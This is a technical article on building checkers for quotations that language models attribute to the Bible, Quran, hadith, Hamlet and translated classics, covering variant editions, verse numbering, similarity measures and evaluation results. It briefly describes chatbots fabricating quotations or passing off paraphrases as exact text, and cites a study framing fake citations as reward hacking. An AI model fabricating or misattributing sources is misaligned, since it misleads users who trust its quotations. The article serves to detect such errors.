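Counts of shared words and characters fail if a model restates a verse in different vocabulary. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a word or passage, and training gives passages with similar meanings similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

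A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Embeddings can find passages with few words in common, but general-purpose ones also produce convincing false matches. In 2 Samuel 5:1 the tribes of Israel pledge loyalty to David, and in Job 38:4 God asks Job where he was at the creation. Smiley found that E5, a multilingual embedding model, gave these unrelated verses a similarity of 0.87. The Samuel verse and its parallel, 1 Chronicles 11:1, scored 0.97. Because E5 gives almost any two verses of biblical Hebrew a high score, a threshold that looks strict may exclude very little.

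Smiley trained a Hebrew model, MiqraBERT, on 825 pairs of parallel passages and 825 random pairs, which moved the two groups' similarity scores much further apart. Psalm 23:1 and Ezekiel 34:2 both mention shepherds but are not parallel, and their similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.02. The model ranked a verse's known parallel among the top ten of 68,125 verses and half-verses 87% of the time for narrative and 9% of the time for poetry. The poetic pairs are mostly half-lines that express the same idea in different words. They are not misquotations, but a loosely reworded psalm might be just as hard to find.

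In a study of English literature, Liebl and Burghardt used a tool with embeddings of single words to search 31 novels for 73 quotations from *Hamlet*. About half the quotations were verbatim or nearly so. When they tuned the tool for difficult quotations, the embeddings had no effect at the best settings, because many of these quotations kept only one or two of Shakespeare's words and the tool did best by searching for those words. Newer models that represent whole sentences might do better.

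A high similarity score is also poor evidence that a quotation is exact. 2 Kings 24:20 and Jeremiah 52:3 differ by a few Hebrew letters, and MiqraBERT gives them a similarity of 0.974. A verse with "not" removed would probably score about as high in many embedding models. Embeddings are useful for finding candidates, but a program still has to compare the words.

### Short quotations, repeated formulas and parallel passages

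A short quotation has few words to match, so an altered version can be identical to text elsewhere in the edition. If a model misquotes "Jesus wept" (John 11:35) as "Jesus cried", the word error rate is 50%, but the altered version is an exact substring of Mark 15:37, "And Jesus cried with a loud voice". A checker that ignores the cited reference will accept the misquotation.

When ACT matched pairs of words, it found 90% of the quotations that experts had marked, but only 44% of its matches were correct. Requiring three words raised the share of correct matches to 86% but lowered the share of quotations found to 74%. The full version starts from single words but also considers how rare the words are and whether nearby text quotes the same verse. It found 89% of the quotations, and 94% of its matches were correct.

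To measure rarity, ACT adds up $-\log P(w)$ for the words in a match, where $P(w)$ is the proportion of words in the Bible that are $w$. This can overrate a stock phrase made of fairly uncommon words. Another method, which Smiley describes, counts whole combinations of words and keeps only those that occur in three or fewer verses. Without such a filter, a search for pairs of words in a 198-word extract from the Hebrew novelist S. Y. Agnon returned 4,937 possible matches, of which fewer than 1% were correct. With the filter, the method found 86% of the allusions an expert had identified in a chapter by another novelist, and 81% of its matches were valid.

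Filtering by rarity helps with allusions, but a checker cannot discard a claimed quotation just because it is common. The question "Which of your Lord's blessings will you deny?" occurs 31 times in surah 55 of the Quran, so a citation to any of those 31 verses is correct.

Whole passages recur too. 2 Kings 19 and Isaiah 37 tell the same story of an Assyrian threat to Jerusalem, and their first verses are identical in Hebrew. The system built by ElKoumy and colleagues stops at the first match, which is enough to judge the wording alone. If a checker also judged references, stopping at 2 Kings 19:1 would make a correct citation of Isaiah 37:1 look like a misattribution. Such a checker should collect every exact match before judging the reference.

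When two passages are nearly identical, the type of error can be uncertain. In the New Revised Standard Version, Exodus 20:8 reads "Remember the sabbath day, and keep it holy", while Deuteronomy 5:12 begins "Observe the sabbath day and keep it holy". If a model cites Exodus but writes "Observe", it has either changed one word of Exodus or quoted Deuteronomy exactly under the wrong reference. A checker cannot tell which from the text alone, so it should report both possibilities.

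## Genuine variants in translations, manuscripts and printed editions

A quotation that doesn't match the reference edition may match another edition exactly. In 2016 the publisher Crossway changed Genesis 3:16 in its English Standard Version (ESV) from "Your desire shall be for your husband, and he shall rule over you" to "Your desire shall be contrary to your husband, but he shall rule over you". Crossway changed it back in 2025, as Christianity Today (2025) reported. A checker that holds only the current ESV will find three word edits in the 2016 wording, a word error rate of 23%, and report a serious alteration, even though the quotation matches ESVs printed between the two changes.

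### Bibles that change under one name

Crossway also revised the ESV in 2002, 2007 and 2011, according to Patheos' *The ESV's Updated Translation*, which counts 68 changed words in the 2025 revision. Crossway's *ESV Bible Translation Update* gives the rate of change as about one word in 11,000, so nearly all quotations will match both the old and the new text. But the exceptions can matter a great deal to readers. In John 1:18, the 2025 revision changed "the only God" to "God the only Son", according to ChurchLeaders' *ESV Announces Translation Revision to 'Desire' References in Genesis 3:16 and 4:7*.

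Crossway had intended the 2016 text of the ESV to be permanent, but then decided to update it periodically instead, according to Christianity Today (2016). It expected almost all of its more than 540 editions in print to have the new text by fall 2026, and older copies will stay in use for decades. A checker therefore needs to store the year of each ESV text as well as the name.

The wording of the King James Version has also varied between printings since 1611. At the end of Ruth 3:15, one printing from that year has "he went" into the city and another has "she went". The Victorian editor F. H. A. Scrivener compared the early printings, and his notes, available on Biblia, list "she" in a long series of later editions up to 1769 and beyond. But his own 1873 edition has "he", according to FaithSaves' *Ruth 3:15—"he" or "she"?*.

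Most King James Bibles now follow the text that Benjamin Blayney edited at Oxford in 1769. In Ezekiel 1:17, Blayney changed "they returned not when they went" to "they turned not when they went", and in 1 Kings 16:23 he changed "one" to "first", according to Grace Life Bible Church's *Lesson 255 Assessing the Printed History of the King James Text* (2025). *Lesson 254 Assessing the Printed History of the King James Text* (Ross, 2025) gives two examples of nouns that changed number. "The names of other gods" in Exodus 23:13 became "the name of other gods", and the "snare" of Psalm 141:9 became "snares". A program that compares quotations only with the 1769 text cannot distinguish these 1611 wordings from small errors by a language model.

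Translations sometimes differ by a whole sentence. In the King James Version, 1 John 5:7 names three heavenly witnesses: "the Father, the Word, and the Holy Ghost: and these three are one". Textual scholars regard these words as a later addition, and most modern translations leave them out of the main text. Verse 7 in the NIV reads only "For there are three that testify". The King James Version also includes Acts 8:37, the Ethiopian official's confession of faith, in its main text. The NIV moves that verse to a footnote, so its numbering goes from 8:36 to 8:38.

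Whether a quotation is correct can depend on which edition the answer names. A checker with only modern translations might call the King James wording of 1 John 5:7 a fabrication, a serious mistake because Christians have long cited the verse in support of the Trinity. But if a chatbot presents the same words as the NIV text, the quotation is wrong.

### Readings of the Quran

The earliest Quran manuscripts have no vowel signs and few of the dots that distinguish one Arabic consonant from another. Van Putten (2024), in *Textual Criticism of the Quran*, describes how prominent reciters, mainly in the eighth century, passed on their own ways of reading this text. Muslim scholars eventually accepted ten readings as canonical, each in two versions named after their transmitters. The version of Hafs, which the 1924 Cairo edition prints, is by far the most widespread today. The version of Warsh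 dominates in North Africa.

The Hafs and Warsh readings of the Quran differ in the opening surah, which Muslims recite in every daily prayer. In Quran 1:4, Hafs has "owner" of the Day of Judgment and Warsh has "king". Both readings are recognised, so a model that produces the Warsh wording for a user in Morocco has quoted the verse correctly. The table lists this difference and four others.

| Verse | Hafs | Warsh |
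|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | *māliki*, "owner" | *maliki*, "king" |
| 2:85 | *taʿmalūna*, "you do" | *yaʿmalūna*, "they do" |
| 19:19 | *li-ahaba*, "that I may give" | *li-yahaba*, "that He may give" |
| 21:4 | *qāla*, "he said" | *qul*, "say!" |
| 42:30 | *fa-bimā*, "then it is for what" | *bimā*, "it is for what" |

Removing vowel marks before the comparison does not solve the problem, because several of these pairs also differ in their consonants. It does hide some other variants that differ only in their vowels. For example, in Quran 5:6, on washing before prayer, one vowel determines whether believers should wash or wipe their feet, and Sunni and Shia practice differs on this point. Van Putten notes that the two transmissions from a single reader, Asim, differ in that vowel.

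Most differences between the readings of the Quran affect only pronunciation. Van Putten prints five ways of reciting verse 26:39, all with the same meaning, and says that almost every verse has such differences. Ordinary typed Arabic does not show most of them, so they matter mainly to a program that checks recitation or fully vowelled text.

English translations of the Quran vary for other reasons. Radiance Weekly's *Malik Yawm Al Deen* reviewed 36 English versions of the opening surah and found "Master" in 19, "King" in five, "Ruler" in three and "Owner" in two. "King" suggests the Warsh reading, but "Master" could translate either Arabic word. A checker should therefore compare an English quotation with English editions rather than try to infer the Arabic reading behind it.

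A translation can even erase the variant. A hadith in the collection of Abu Dawud, a ninth-century scholar, records that the Prophet and the first caliphs read the verse one way and that Marwan, a later caliph, was the first to read it the other way. The English text in Amrayn's *Sunan Abu Dawood 4000* spells both readings "maliki", so a reader cannot tell from it how Marwan's reading differed from the earlier one.

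### One hadith, several wordings

The report that actions depend on intentions appears seven times in al-Bukhari's collection, and its wording varies. Narrators often preserved the sense of a saying in slightly different words, and the compilers recorded the versions they received. The table compares two of al-Bukhari's versions with the one in Muslim's collection. All three are authentic by the standards of Sunni scholarship.

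| Collection and number | Opening words | Clause about emigrating "to God and His Messenger" |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Bukhari 1 | *innamā l-aʿmālu bi-n-niyyāt*, "actions are only by intentions" | Absent |
| Al-Bukhari 54 | *al-aʿmālu bi-n-niyyah*, "actions are by intention" | Present |
| Muslim 1907 | *innamā l-aʿmālu bi-n-niyyah*, "actions are only by intention" | Present |

Suppose a chatbot cites al-Bukhari 1 for a quotation that opens with the plural *niyyāt* and includes the clause about emigrating to God and His Messenger. Every phrase is authentic, but al-Bukhari 1 lacks that clause. The quotation is a conflation unless another recognised collection has the whole text as quoted. A checker with only al-Bukhari 1 would report that the model had added a clause, but would not identify the clause's source.

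### Three early texts of *Hamlet*

*Hamlet* survives in three early printings: the First Quarto of 1603, the Second Quarto of 1604 and the First Folio of 1623. In Hamlet's first soliloquy, the Second Quarto has "sallied flesh" and the Folio has "solid flesh", but many modern editions print "sullied" instead. Shakespeare Online's *Hamlet Soliloquy Glossary* notes that the Arden edition has "sullied" and the New Cambridge edition "solid".

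There are good arguments for both "solid" and "sullied". "Solid" fits the image of flesh that might melt. *Hamlet's 'Sullied' or 'Solid' Flesh* (2007) sets out the scholar J. Dover Wilson's case that Shakespeare wrote "sullied" and that "sallied" is a misprint. Wilson pointed to "slight sallies" elsewhere in the Second Quarto, where the sense seems to require "sullies". A checker doesn't need to settle the dispute, because both words appear in respected editions.

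A modern edition can combine the early texts. The Folger Shakespeare Library's *Textual Notes* show which early printing supplied each word of its *Hamlet*. In "How weary, stale, flat, and unprofitable / Seem to me", from the same speech, "weary" comes from the Folio (the Second Quarto has "wary") and "Seem" comes from the Second Quarto (the Folio has "Seemes"). A program that checked quotations against only the two early texts would wrongly flag an accurate quotation of the Folger edition as a conflation.

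The First Quarto differs much more. Its most famous speech begins "To be, or not to be, I there's the point", where "I" means "aye", and Hamlet then asks of death and sleep, "is that all?" The speech also comes earlier in the play, in what is act 2 in other texts, according to Shakespeare Navigators' *Note to Hamlet, 3.1.56*. A checker that uses a standard edition would match the first six words and probably treat the rest as invented. But a user who asks for the speech from *Hamlet* almost certainly wants the familiar version, so an answer that gives the 1603 text should identify it.

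Pages about these variants can misquote the editions, so they are not a safe substitute for them. *Bad Hamlet?*, an account of the First Quarto, misquotes the line as "I that's the point". Internet Shakespeare Editions' *Printing, and problems in Shakespeare's text* gives "this too, too sallied flesh" as the reading of both quartos, but the same site's transcription, *Hamlet (Quarto 1, 1603)*, has "this too much grieu'd and sallied flesh". A model could learn both mistakes from these pages, and a checker is meant to catch mistakes of this kind.

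Even surviving copies of the First Folio differ, because the printers corrected pages during the print run and bound the uncorrected sheets with the rest. The transcriber of Project Gutenberg's *Hamlet* worked from a composite of the best pages of more than 30 copies. These differences will not matter for most quotations, but a program that reports a one-letter error should record which transcription it used.

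### Classics in translation

The dozens of English translations of the *Iliad* differ even in their first lines, and none has the authority of the Greek. Samuel Butler's prose version of 1898 opens "Sing, O goddess, the anger of Achilles". Alexander Pope's verse translation of 1715 opened with "The wrath of Peleus' son, the direful spring", which he later changed to "Achilles' wrath, to Greece the direful spring". All three lines are exact quotations from published translations.

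If a chatbot puts an English line in quotation marks and credits it to Homer without naming a translator, a checker can only look for the line in published translations. Failing to find it proves little unless the search covered most of them. The model may also have made its own translation from the Greek. That translation could be good, but the quotation marks could lead readers to think it was published.

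### Different numbers for the same passage

Editions also number passages differently. The Greek translation of the Psalms joins Psalms 9 and 10 of the Hebrew text into one, joins 114 and 115, and splits 116 and 147 into two psalms each. For most of the book, the Greek number is therefore one lower than the Hebrew number. The Latin Vulgate and many Catholic and Orthodox Bibles follow the Greek numbering.

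| Psalms in the Hebrew numbering | Psalms in the Greek numbering |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–8 |
| 9 and 10 | 9 |
| 11–113 | 10–112 |
| 114 and 115 | 113 |
| 116:1–9 | 114 |
| 116:10–19 | 115 |
| 117–146 | 116–145 |
| 147:1–11 | 146 |
| 147:12–20 | 147 |
| 148–150 | 148–150 |

In the Douay-Rheims Bible, an English Catholic translation, Psalm 22 contains the line "The Lord ruleth me: and I shall want nothing." In the King James Bible, Psalm 22 begins "My God, my God, why hast thou forsaken me?" A checker that uses only the King James Bible might report that the Douay-Rheims quotation has altered wording and a wrong reference, although the wording and reference are both correct.

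Verse numbers can also differ between editions. Hebrew Bibles often include a psalm's heading in the verse numbering, so "Have mercy upon me, O God" is Psalm 51:1 in the King James Version and 51:3 in the Hebrew. "I will pour out my spirit upon all flesh" is Joel 2:28 in the King James Version and 3:1 in Hebrew editions.

The same passage can have different numbers in different editions. Printings of the Warsh text usually do not count the opening formula ("In the name of God...") as a verse of the first surah, so "king of the Day of Judgment" is 1:3 rather than 1:4. The hadith about Marwan is number 4000 on Amrayn and 4001 in Markaz Al-Huda's *Sunan Abu Dawud Hadith 4001*. Hamlet's line about his flesh is 1.2.133 in the Folger edition and 1.2.129 in Shakespeare Navigators' *Note to Hamlet, 1.2.129*.

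These differences are mostly regular, so a checker can handle them with conversion tables. It should convert the reference before it marks a quotation as misplaced. The tables create a small risk, because if a model misnumbers a psalm by one, the error may match the Greek numbering and look correct. When an answer cites the King James Version, the checker should therefore accept only that version's numbers.

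### A procedure for several editions

A checker can allow for genuine variants without letting every altered quotation through:

1. Record the edition that the answer names, with its year, reading or collection number if the answer gives one.
2. Compare the quotation with that edition.
3. If the answer names no edition, compare the quotation with each text on a list of accepted editions.
4. Accept the quotation only if one edition contains the whole of it.
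5. Report every edition that matches.

If the quotation is not in the edition the answer cites, the checker should still search the others. If the words appear in another edition, the quotation is genuine but attributed to the wrong edition. If the answer gives only "ESV", the checker should search every revision of the ESV.

Step 4 prevents mixtures from passing. Let $E_1,\dots,E_k$ be the accepted editions, and let $d(q,E_i)$ be the edit distance in words between the quotation $q$ and the closest continuous passage in edition $E_i$, after normalisation. The quotation passes if

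$$\min_i d(q,E_i)=0$$

Under a weaker rule, a quotation would pass if each of its phrases occurred in at least one edition. The John 3:16 reply that blended the NIV with the King James Version nearly passes that rule, but it fails the stricter one because neither translation contains the whole quotation.

The table applies the procedure to some short examples. The claimed quotations are invented, but the editions have the wording shown.

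| Claimed quotation | Edition named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "contrary to your husband, but he shall rule over you" (Genesis 3:16) | ESV | Exact match with the 2016 text; the 2001 and 2025 texts differ |
| "contrary to your husband, and he shall rule over you" (Genesis 3:16) | ESV | No match; mixes the 2016 text with that of 2001 or 2025 |
| "Your desire shall be for your husband" (Genesis 3:16) | King James | Genuine wording under the wrong name; matches the ESV of 2001 and 2025 and the New King James Version |
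| "The Lord ruleth me: and I shall want nothing" (Psalm 22) | None | Exact match with the Douay-Rheims, and a correct reference in its numbering |
| "this too too sullied flesh" (*Hamlet*) | First Folio | Not in the Folio, which has "solid"; matches the Folger edition |

The second example differs from the 2016 text by one word, a difference nobody would notice without comparing the editions. A strict rule should still reject it if the answer presents it as a quotation from the ESV, because no edition of the ESV contains the sentence.

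Reporting the match in step 5 also helps the reader. Someone with a newer Bible can see from "Exact, ESV 2016" why their wording differs, but would be left wondering which text is wrong if the report said only "correct". For the First Quarto's "To be, or not to be", the edition name is the most useful part of the report.

### Accepting too few editions, or too many

A checker that has only a few editions will produce false alarms, and some readers will get more of them than others. With only the King James Version, it would flag most accurate quotations from modern translations. With only the Cairo Quran, it would flag accurate quotations from the text North African readers use, where it differs from the Cairo edition. Users who keep seeing false alarms will probably start to ignore all warnings, including those about real errors.

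A long list makes it more likely that an altered quotation will match something by accident. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a particular kind of alteration has a 2% chance of coinciding with the wording of any one edition, and that the editions are independent. With $k$ editions, the chance that at least one matches is

$$1-(1-0.02)^k$$

That is 2% for one edition, about 10% for five and 55% for forty. In practice, translators borrow heavily from one another, so the true figure would rise more slowly. Short quotations would again be the most at risk.

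The list also needs a standard for which texts to accept, because old and scholarly books preserve wordings that communities of readers reject. In Quran 3:43, the standard text tells Mary to prostrate herself and then bow. Van Putten describes reports that the codex of Ibn Masud, a companion of the Prophet, reversed the two. That wording is valuable historical evidence but not a canonical reading, so a checker should flag it if a chatbot gives it as the Quran without explanation.

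This problem is worse for hadith. The twelfth-century scholar Ibn al-Jawzi compiled a large book of reports he judged forged. A program that searched every classical Arabic book and accepted any match could therefore approve a saying because it appears in a collection of forgeries.

A sensible compromise is to store many texts but give each one a status, such as current edition, superseded edition, canonical reading or historical variant. The program can then use all of them to trace a wording's source but accept only those that suit the request. Someone with authority in the tradition should assign the statuses, since an engineer is unlikely to know which hadith collections a community trusts. No published test seems to have measured how false alarms and missed errors change as more texts are added, so how many to store is still a matter of judgment.

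### Judging against several translations at once

*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) offers a model for the harder cases. The researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 translate 1,700 passages of the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, and compared each result with published English translations by the monks Sujato, Thanissaro and Bodhi. The three monks often word the same line quite differently, so the researchers used their versions to define a range of acceptable translations.

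The team first computed embeddings of the three human versions, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and their average, $\bar r$. For a model's translation with embedding $c$, they then calculated its *drift*:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{\lVert c-\bar r\rVert}{\tfrac13\left(\lVert r_1-\bar r\rVert+\lVert r_2-\bar r\rVert+\lVert r_3-\bar r\rVert\right)}$$

A drift of 1 means the model's version is as far from the average as the human versions typically are. Dividing by the human spread makes the measure stricter where the translators agree and more lenient where they differ. The team left out passages where two human versions were nearly identical, because those passages would have made the range too narrow.

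About 18% of the translations (1,203 of 6,800) had a drift above 1.5. The team had three other language models judge each of these instead of automatically counting it as an error. The judges received the Pali, the three human versions and the candidate translation, but not the name of the model that wrote it. A majority vote classed each translation as a valid variation, a minor error or a major error that would mislead a reader.

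| Drift | Translations judged | Valid | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| 2.0–3.0 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% |
| Above 3.0 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% |

Distance from the human versions, or drift, was useful for flagging possible errors but unreliable for deciding whether a translation was wrong. In one passage, the daughters of the demon Mara promise to capture the Buddha and bring him under Mara's power. A model had them capture Mara instead, a major error with a drift of 2.48. A model's compact but accurate translation of a monk's reply in another passage had a drift of 4.67, so any cut-off that flagged the error would also have flagged the accurate translation.

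One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 300 translations for comparison, but no independent expert checked the labels. The panel of judging models found 10 of the 15 major errors the researcher had labelled, and about half of all the errors. Of the 200 translations in the sample with a drift of 1.5 or less, 38 contained an error, though only three of those were major.

A quotation checker can borrow the overall design: several references, a first comparison that takes little compute, closer judgment of the doubtful cases, and a sample labelled by people to show how reliable the judgments are. But it needs a different test, because Metzger and colleagues asked whether a new translation was acceptable. A good translation in new words passes their test, but it is a false quotation if a chatbot presents it as Bhikkhu Bodhi's.

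A checker should compare a quotation's words with each version separately rather than with an average of the references, because a blend of several translations may be closer to the average than any of the originals is. For example, Bodhi's version of the monk's reply begins "I do not know what the time might be", and Sujato's has "it's hidden and unseen". Joining the two phrases makes a reasonable translation that neither translator published. After the separate comparisons, the judging models should assess any differences that remain unexplained.

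### Copyright and the choice of editions

The checker needs the text of each edition, and many modern editions are under copyright. Publishers commonly let people quote a limited number of verses, but a program has to search the complete text. A company will generally need a licence to store the whole NIV or ESV.

Licensing concerns kept Metzger and colleagues from publishing three translations that anyone can read online. Sujato has released his for any use, Thanissaro's licence excludes commercial use, and Bodhi's excludes both commercial use and derivative works. Because matching the translations line by line might count as making a derivative work, the team instead released the passage numbers and their code so that other researchers can rebuild the collection.

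Use of old texts can also be restricted. Internet Shakespeare Editions claims copyright in its edition of the 1603 *Hamlet* and allows free use only for educational, non-profit purposes. A company could avoid this restriction by paying to have the play transcribed from photographs of an original copy.

A collection of older translations, such as the King James Bible and Pope's Homer, is the cheapest to assemble. It would work worst for readers of modern translations, because it would fail to find their accurate quotations. If a publisher offers an online search of its text, a checker could send the quotation there and store only the result. The checker should report "not checked" for any edition it cannot consult, since "not found" would imply that it had searched that edition.

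## Telling an altered quotation from a paraphrase and an invention

By this stage, a checker has the claimed quotation, the most similar passage it could find and a list of accepted editions. If one of those editions contains the whole quotation, the wording is correct. Otherwise, the checker has to work out whether the model altered a real passage, paraphrased one or invented the text.

### A decision table

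Whether text is an altered quotation, a paraphrase, or an invention depends on how close its wording and meaning are to a real passage and how strongly the answer presents it as exact. Wording is *close* if enough distinctive words survive, in roughly the right order, to identify the passage, and *distant* otherwise.

Quotation marks and phrases such as "word for word" strongly signal that the wording is exact. A user who asks for the text of a verse will also take the reply as exact, with or without quotation marks. "The psalm says that God provides" is a weaker signal, because English speakers normally use "says that" to restate something, and "in other words" doesn't signal exactness at all.

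| Wording | Meaning | Claims to be exact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to one accepted edition | Not needed | Either | Exact quotation |
| Close | Same | Yes | Alteration, sense kept |
| Close | Changed | Yes | Alteration, sense changed |
| Distant | Same | Yes | Paraphrase presented as a quotation |
| Distant | No passage has it | Yes | Fabrication, or "no source found" |
| Close or distant | Same | No | Paraphrase, no error |
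| Close or distant | Changed, or no passage has it | No | Not a misquotation, but possibly a false statement about the source |

If an answer claims to quote a text exactly but its wording differs from the source, that is an error even if the meaning is the same. How much the meaning changes determines only how serious the error is.

The next table applies these rules to Psalm 23:1, which reads "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want" in the King James Version. The other texts in the table are invented and are assumed not to appear in any accepted edition.

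| Case | Text of the answer | Wording | Meaning | Claims to be exact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Psalm 23:1 reads, "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want." | Identical | Same | Yes | Exact quotation |
| One changed word | Psalm 23:1 reads, "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not fear." | Close | Changed | Yes | Alteration, sense changed |
| Honest paraphrase | In other words, God looks after me, so I have everything I need. | Distant | Same | No | Paraphrase, no error |
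| Paraphrase in quotation marks | Psalm 23:1 reads, "God looks after me, so I have everything I need." | Distant | Same | Yes | Paraphrase presented as a quotation |
| Verse with no source | Psalm 23:9 reads, "Blessed is he that soweth in winter." (The psalm has six verses.) | Distant | No passage has it | Yes | Fabrication |

The two paraphrases use the same ten words, and one is an error only because of how the answer introduces it. A program that compares texts without looking at the surrounding sentence cannot distinguish them.

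Alteration and fabrication are harder to tell apart. "The LORD is my lantern; I shall not stumble" differs from Psalm 23:1 in only two of nine words, but the shared words are mostly common ones, and the thought is closer to Psalm 27:1 ("The LORD is my light and my salvation"). The model may have distorted either verse or written a new line on a familiar pattern. Omayrah and colleagues describe the same difficulty with invented Quran verses that share only a word or two with any real one, and suggest that reporting no match may be better than reporting a doubtful one. A checker could report that it found no source and name the most similar verse.

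An exact match also does not show who spoke the words. Ziani (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, describes an answer that attributed a prayer from Quran 7:89 to the prophet Hud, although the speaker is Shuayb. Ziani's error-detection model accepted the answer. The prayer would also pass a text comparison, so a checker has to test the reference and the speaker separately.

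### Why one similarity threshold fails

A single similarity cut-off is simple but unreliable, because dropping one word can reverse a verse's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may share almost no words with the original.

| Version of Psalm 23:1 | Word error rate | Jaccard similarity of the words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall want" | 11% | 0.89 | Reversed |
| "God looks after me, so I have everything I need" | 100% | 0.06 | Same |

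Any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase will also accept the reversal.

Similarity scores between embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning, often follow the wording instead. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a program, taken from a working system, that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps the meaning of the original. The program accepts any rewrite with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. It accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, with scores from 0.832 to 0.9997. One of them, which changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", scored 0.96. The program also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites. Even the best cut-off would have got no more than 58% right when averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% for guessing.

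*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an odder example. Two long sentences, one with "may" and the other with "may very well", had a similarity score of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

Some embedding models can do better. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best models gave the paraphrase the higher score about 79% to 90% of the time. But reversals and paraphrases do not normally have equal overlap. In Frias's examples of natural writing, reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 to the original and faithful restatements about 0.06, much like the two versions of the psalm.

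Frias also tried a formula that used both embedding similarity and word overlap. Frias fitted it on one set of texts and tested it on two others. It scored 75% on the first test set and 53%, little better than guessing, on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Both test sets were small and consisted of software and clinical instructions, so the exact figures may not carry over to scripture.

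A quotation checker can avoid much of this problem because it can check whether the words are right without scoring their meaning. The alignment shows which words changed, and a person or a language model can judge those changes in context. Negations, numbers, names and words of obligation need the most attention. The program that Frias tested did worst on altered quantities and on changes from "must" to "should", which a reader could easily miss in a passage of religious law.

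### Showing that a quotation has no source

To call a quotation a fabrication, a checker has to show that it does not come from any passage in the source. The Quran has a fixed and complete list of verses, so a search of every accepted reading can establish that none contains the claimed words. The quotation could still be a badly garbled version of a real verse, but a specialist can judge this by comparing it with the closest verses.

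A search of the six main Sunni hadith collections misses many other books, including further collections, commentaries and histories. Akbar and colleagues found that chatbots often introduce a hadith with only "The Prophet said" or "A Hadith states", which makes the search harder because a checker doesn't know which collection to start with.

Hadith scholars also use "fabricated" as a grade of reliability, the lowest of four in the test by Abdelaal and colleagues. Ibn al-Jawzi judged the saying "Seek knowledge, even in China" to be a forgery, but it has circulated for more than a thousand years, so a model that quotes it has not made it up. A checker should therefore write "no source found" for text it cannot trace, and give the scholars' grade separately for text it can.

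How much a failed search proves depends on how often the search finds genuine quotations. Suppose a quotation has a probability $g$ of being genuine before the search, and the search finds a share $s$ of genuine quotations. If it finds nothing, the probability that the quotation is genuine after all is

$$\frac{g(1-s)}{g(1-s)+(1-g)}$$

If a quotation has even odds of being genuine before a search, and the search would find 99% of genuine quotations, then failing to find it leaves about a 1% chance that it is genuine. If the search would find only 60%, as might happen with a prolific author whose letters are only partly digitised, the chance is about 29%.

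Research on invented academic references shows how to check that something has no close match among real works. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) needed questions about works that do not exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles, then used embeddings to compare meanings and discarded any question too close to a real work. In a trial, the embedding comparison caught all 30 pairs of near-duplicates. It also wrongly rejected three of six pairs that were related but different, which is the safer error when the aim is to show that a work does not exist.

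Developers of a checker for quotations from Maimonides or Mark Twain could run a similar trial with known quotations, some of them slightly altered, and publish the share the checker finds along with a list of the books it searched. They would need to repeat the trial from time to time, because web searches can become less reliable. When that happened in Naboulsi's study, the language model that relied on them to judge citations failed to confirm some real works and tended to label them fabricated.

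### How accurate the verdicts are

Subtask 1B of *IslamicEval 2025* tested this step. Programs received quotations that specialists had already marked out, and had to label each one correct or incorrect. Mubarak and colleagues report the accuracy of three systems.

| System | All quotations | Quran | Hadith |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCE (ElKoumy and colleagues) | 89.82% | 91.21% | 86.63% |
| BurhanAI (Al Adel and colleagues) | 88.60% | 89.45% | 86.63% |
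| HUMAIN (Omayrah and colleagues) | 86.14% | 90.20% | 76.74% |
| Calling everything correct | 70.00% | not given | not given |

The percentages fit a test set of 570 quotations, 398 from the Quran and 172 from hadiths. If that is right, TCE labelled 512 correctly and BurhanAI 505. The difference of seven quotations is too small to show that one system is better. Labelling every quotation as correct would have produced 171 mistakes, compared with TCE's 58.

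TCE and HUMAIN had nearly opposite policies on which differences from the source to accept. ElKoumy and colleagues (TCE) told GPT-4o to accept a Quran verse only if its words appeared literally in the source, apart from vowel marks and spacing. For a hadith, GPT-4o could accept small paraphrases and changes of order if the core meaning and most of the key phrases remained. Omayrah and colleagues (HUMAIN) allowed small differences in Quran verses but none in hadiths.

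Each policy has a reason. The Quran's wording is fixed, but its spelling varies between digital texts, and hadiths have several authentic wordings. HUMAIN's hadith score was ten points below the other two systems' scores. Its strict rule probably rejected too many accurate hadiths, as it did on the development data, although the systems also differ in other ways.

On the development data, TCE accepted a larger share of false quotations under its strict rule (19 of 70 verses) than under its lenient one (3 of 30 hadiths). ElKoumy and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes mistook text similar to scripture for genuine scripture. Some of the 19 errors may also be due to conflicting rules, since one example in their prompt accepts a three-word excerpt from a Quran verse, but the competition counts an incomplete verse as an error.

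The lenient rule could accept a clause that a model had added. Another example in the prompt accepts a saying that when a thorn pricks a believer, God raises him a degree or removes a sin, although the stored hadith mentions only the sin. In this case the extra clause is authentic, because it appears in another version in Muslim's collection. Storing every version and requiring a match with one of them would be safer.

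### When most warnings are false

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false warnings if most of the quotations it checks are correct. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect quotations, and it checks 1,000 quotations.

| | If 30% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quotations | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong quotations it flags | 270 | 45 |
| Correct quotations | 700 | 950 |
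| Correct quotations it flags by mistake | 70 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 79% | 32% |

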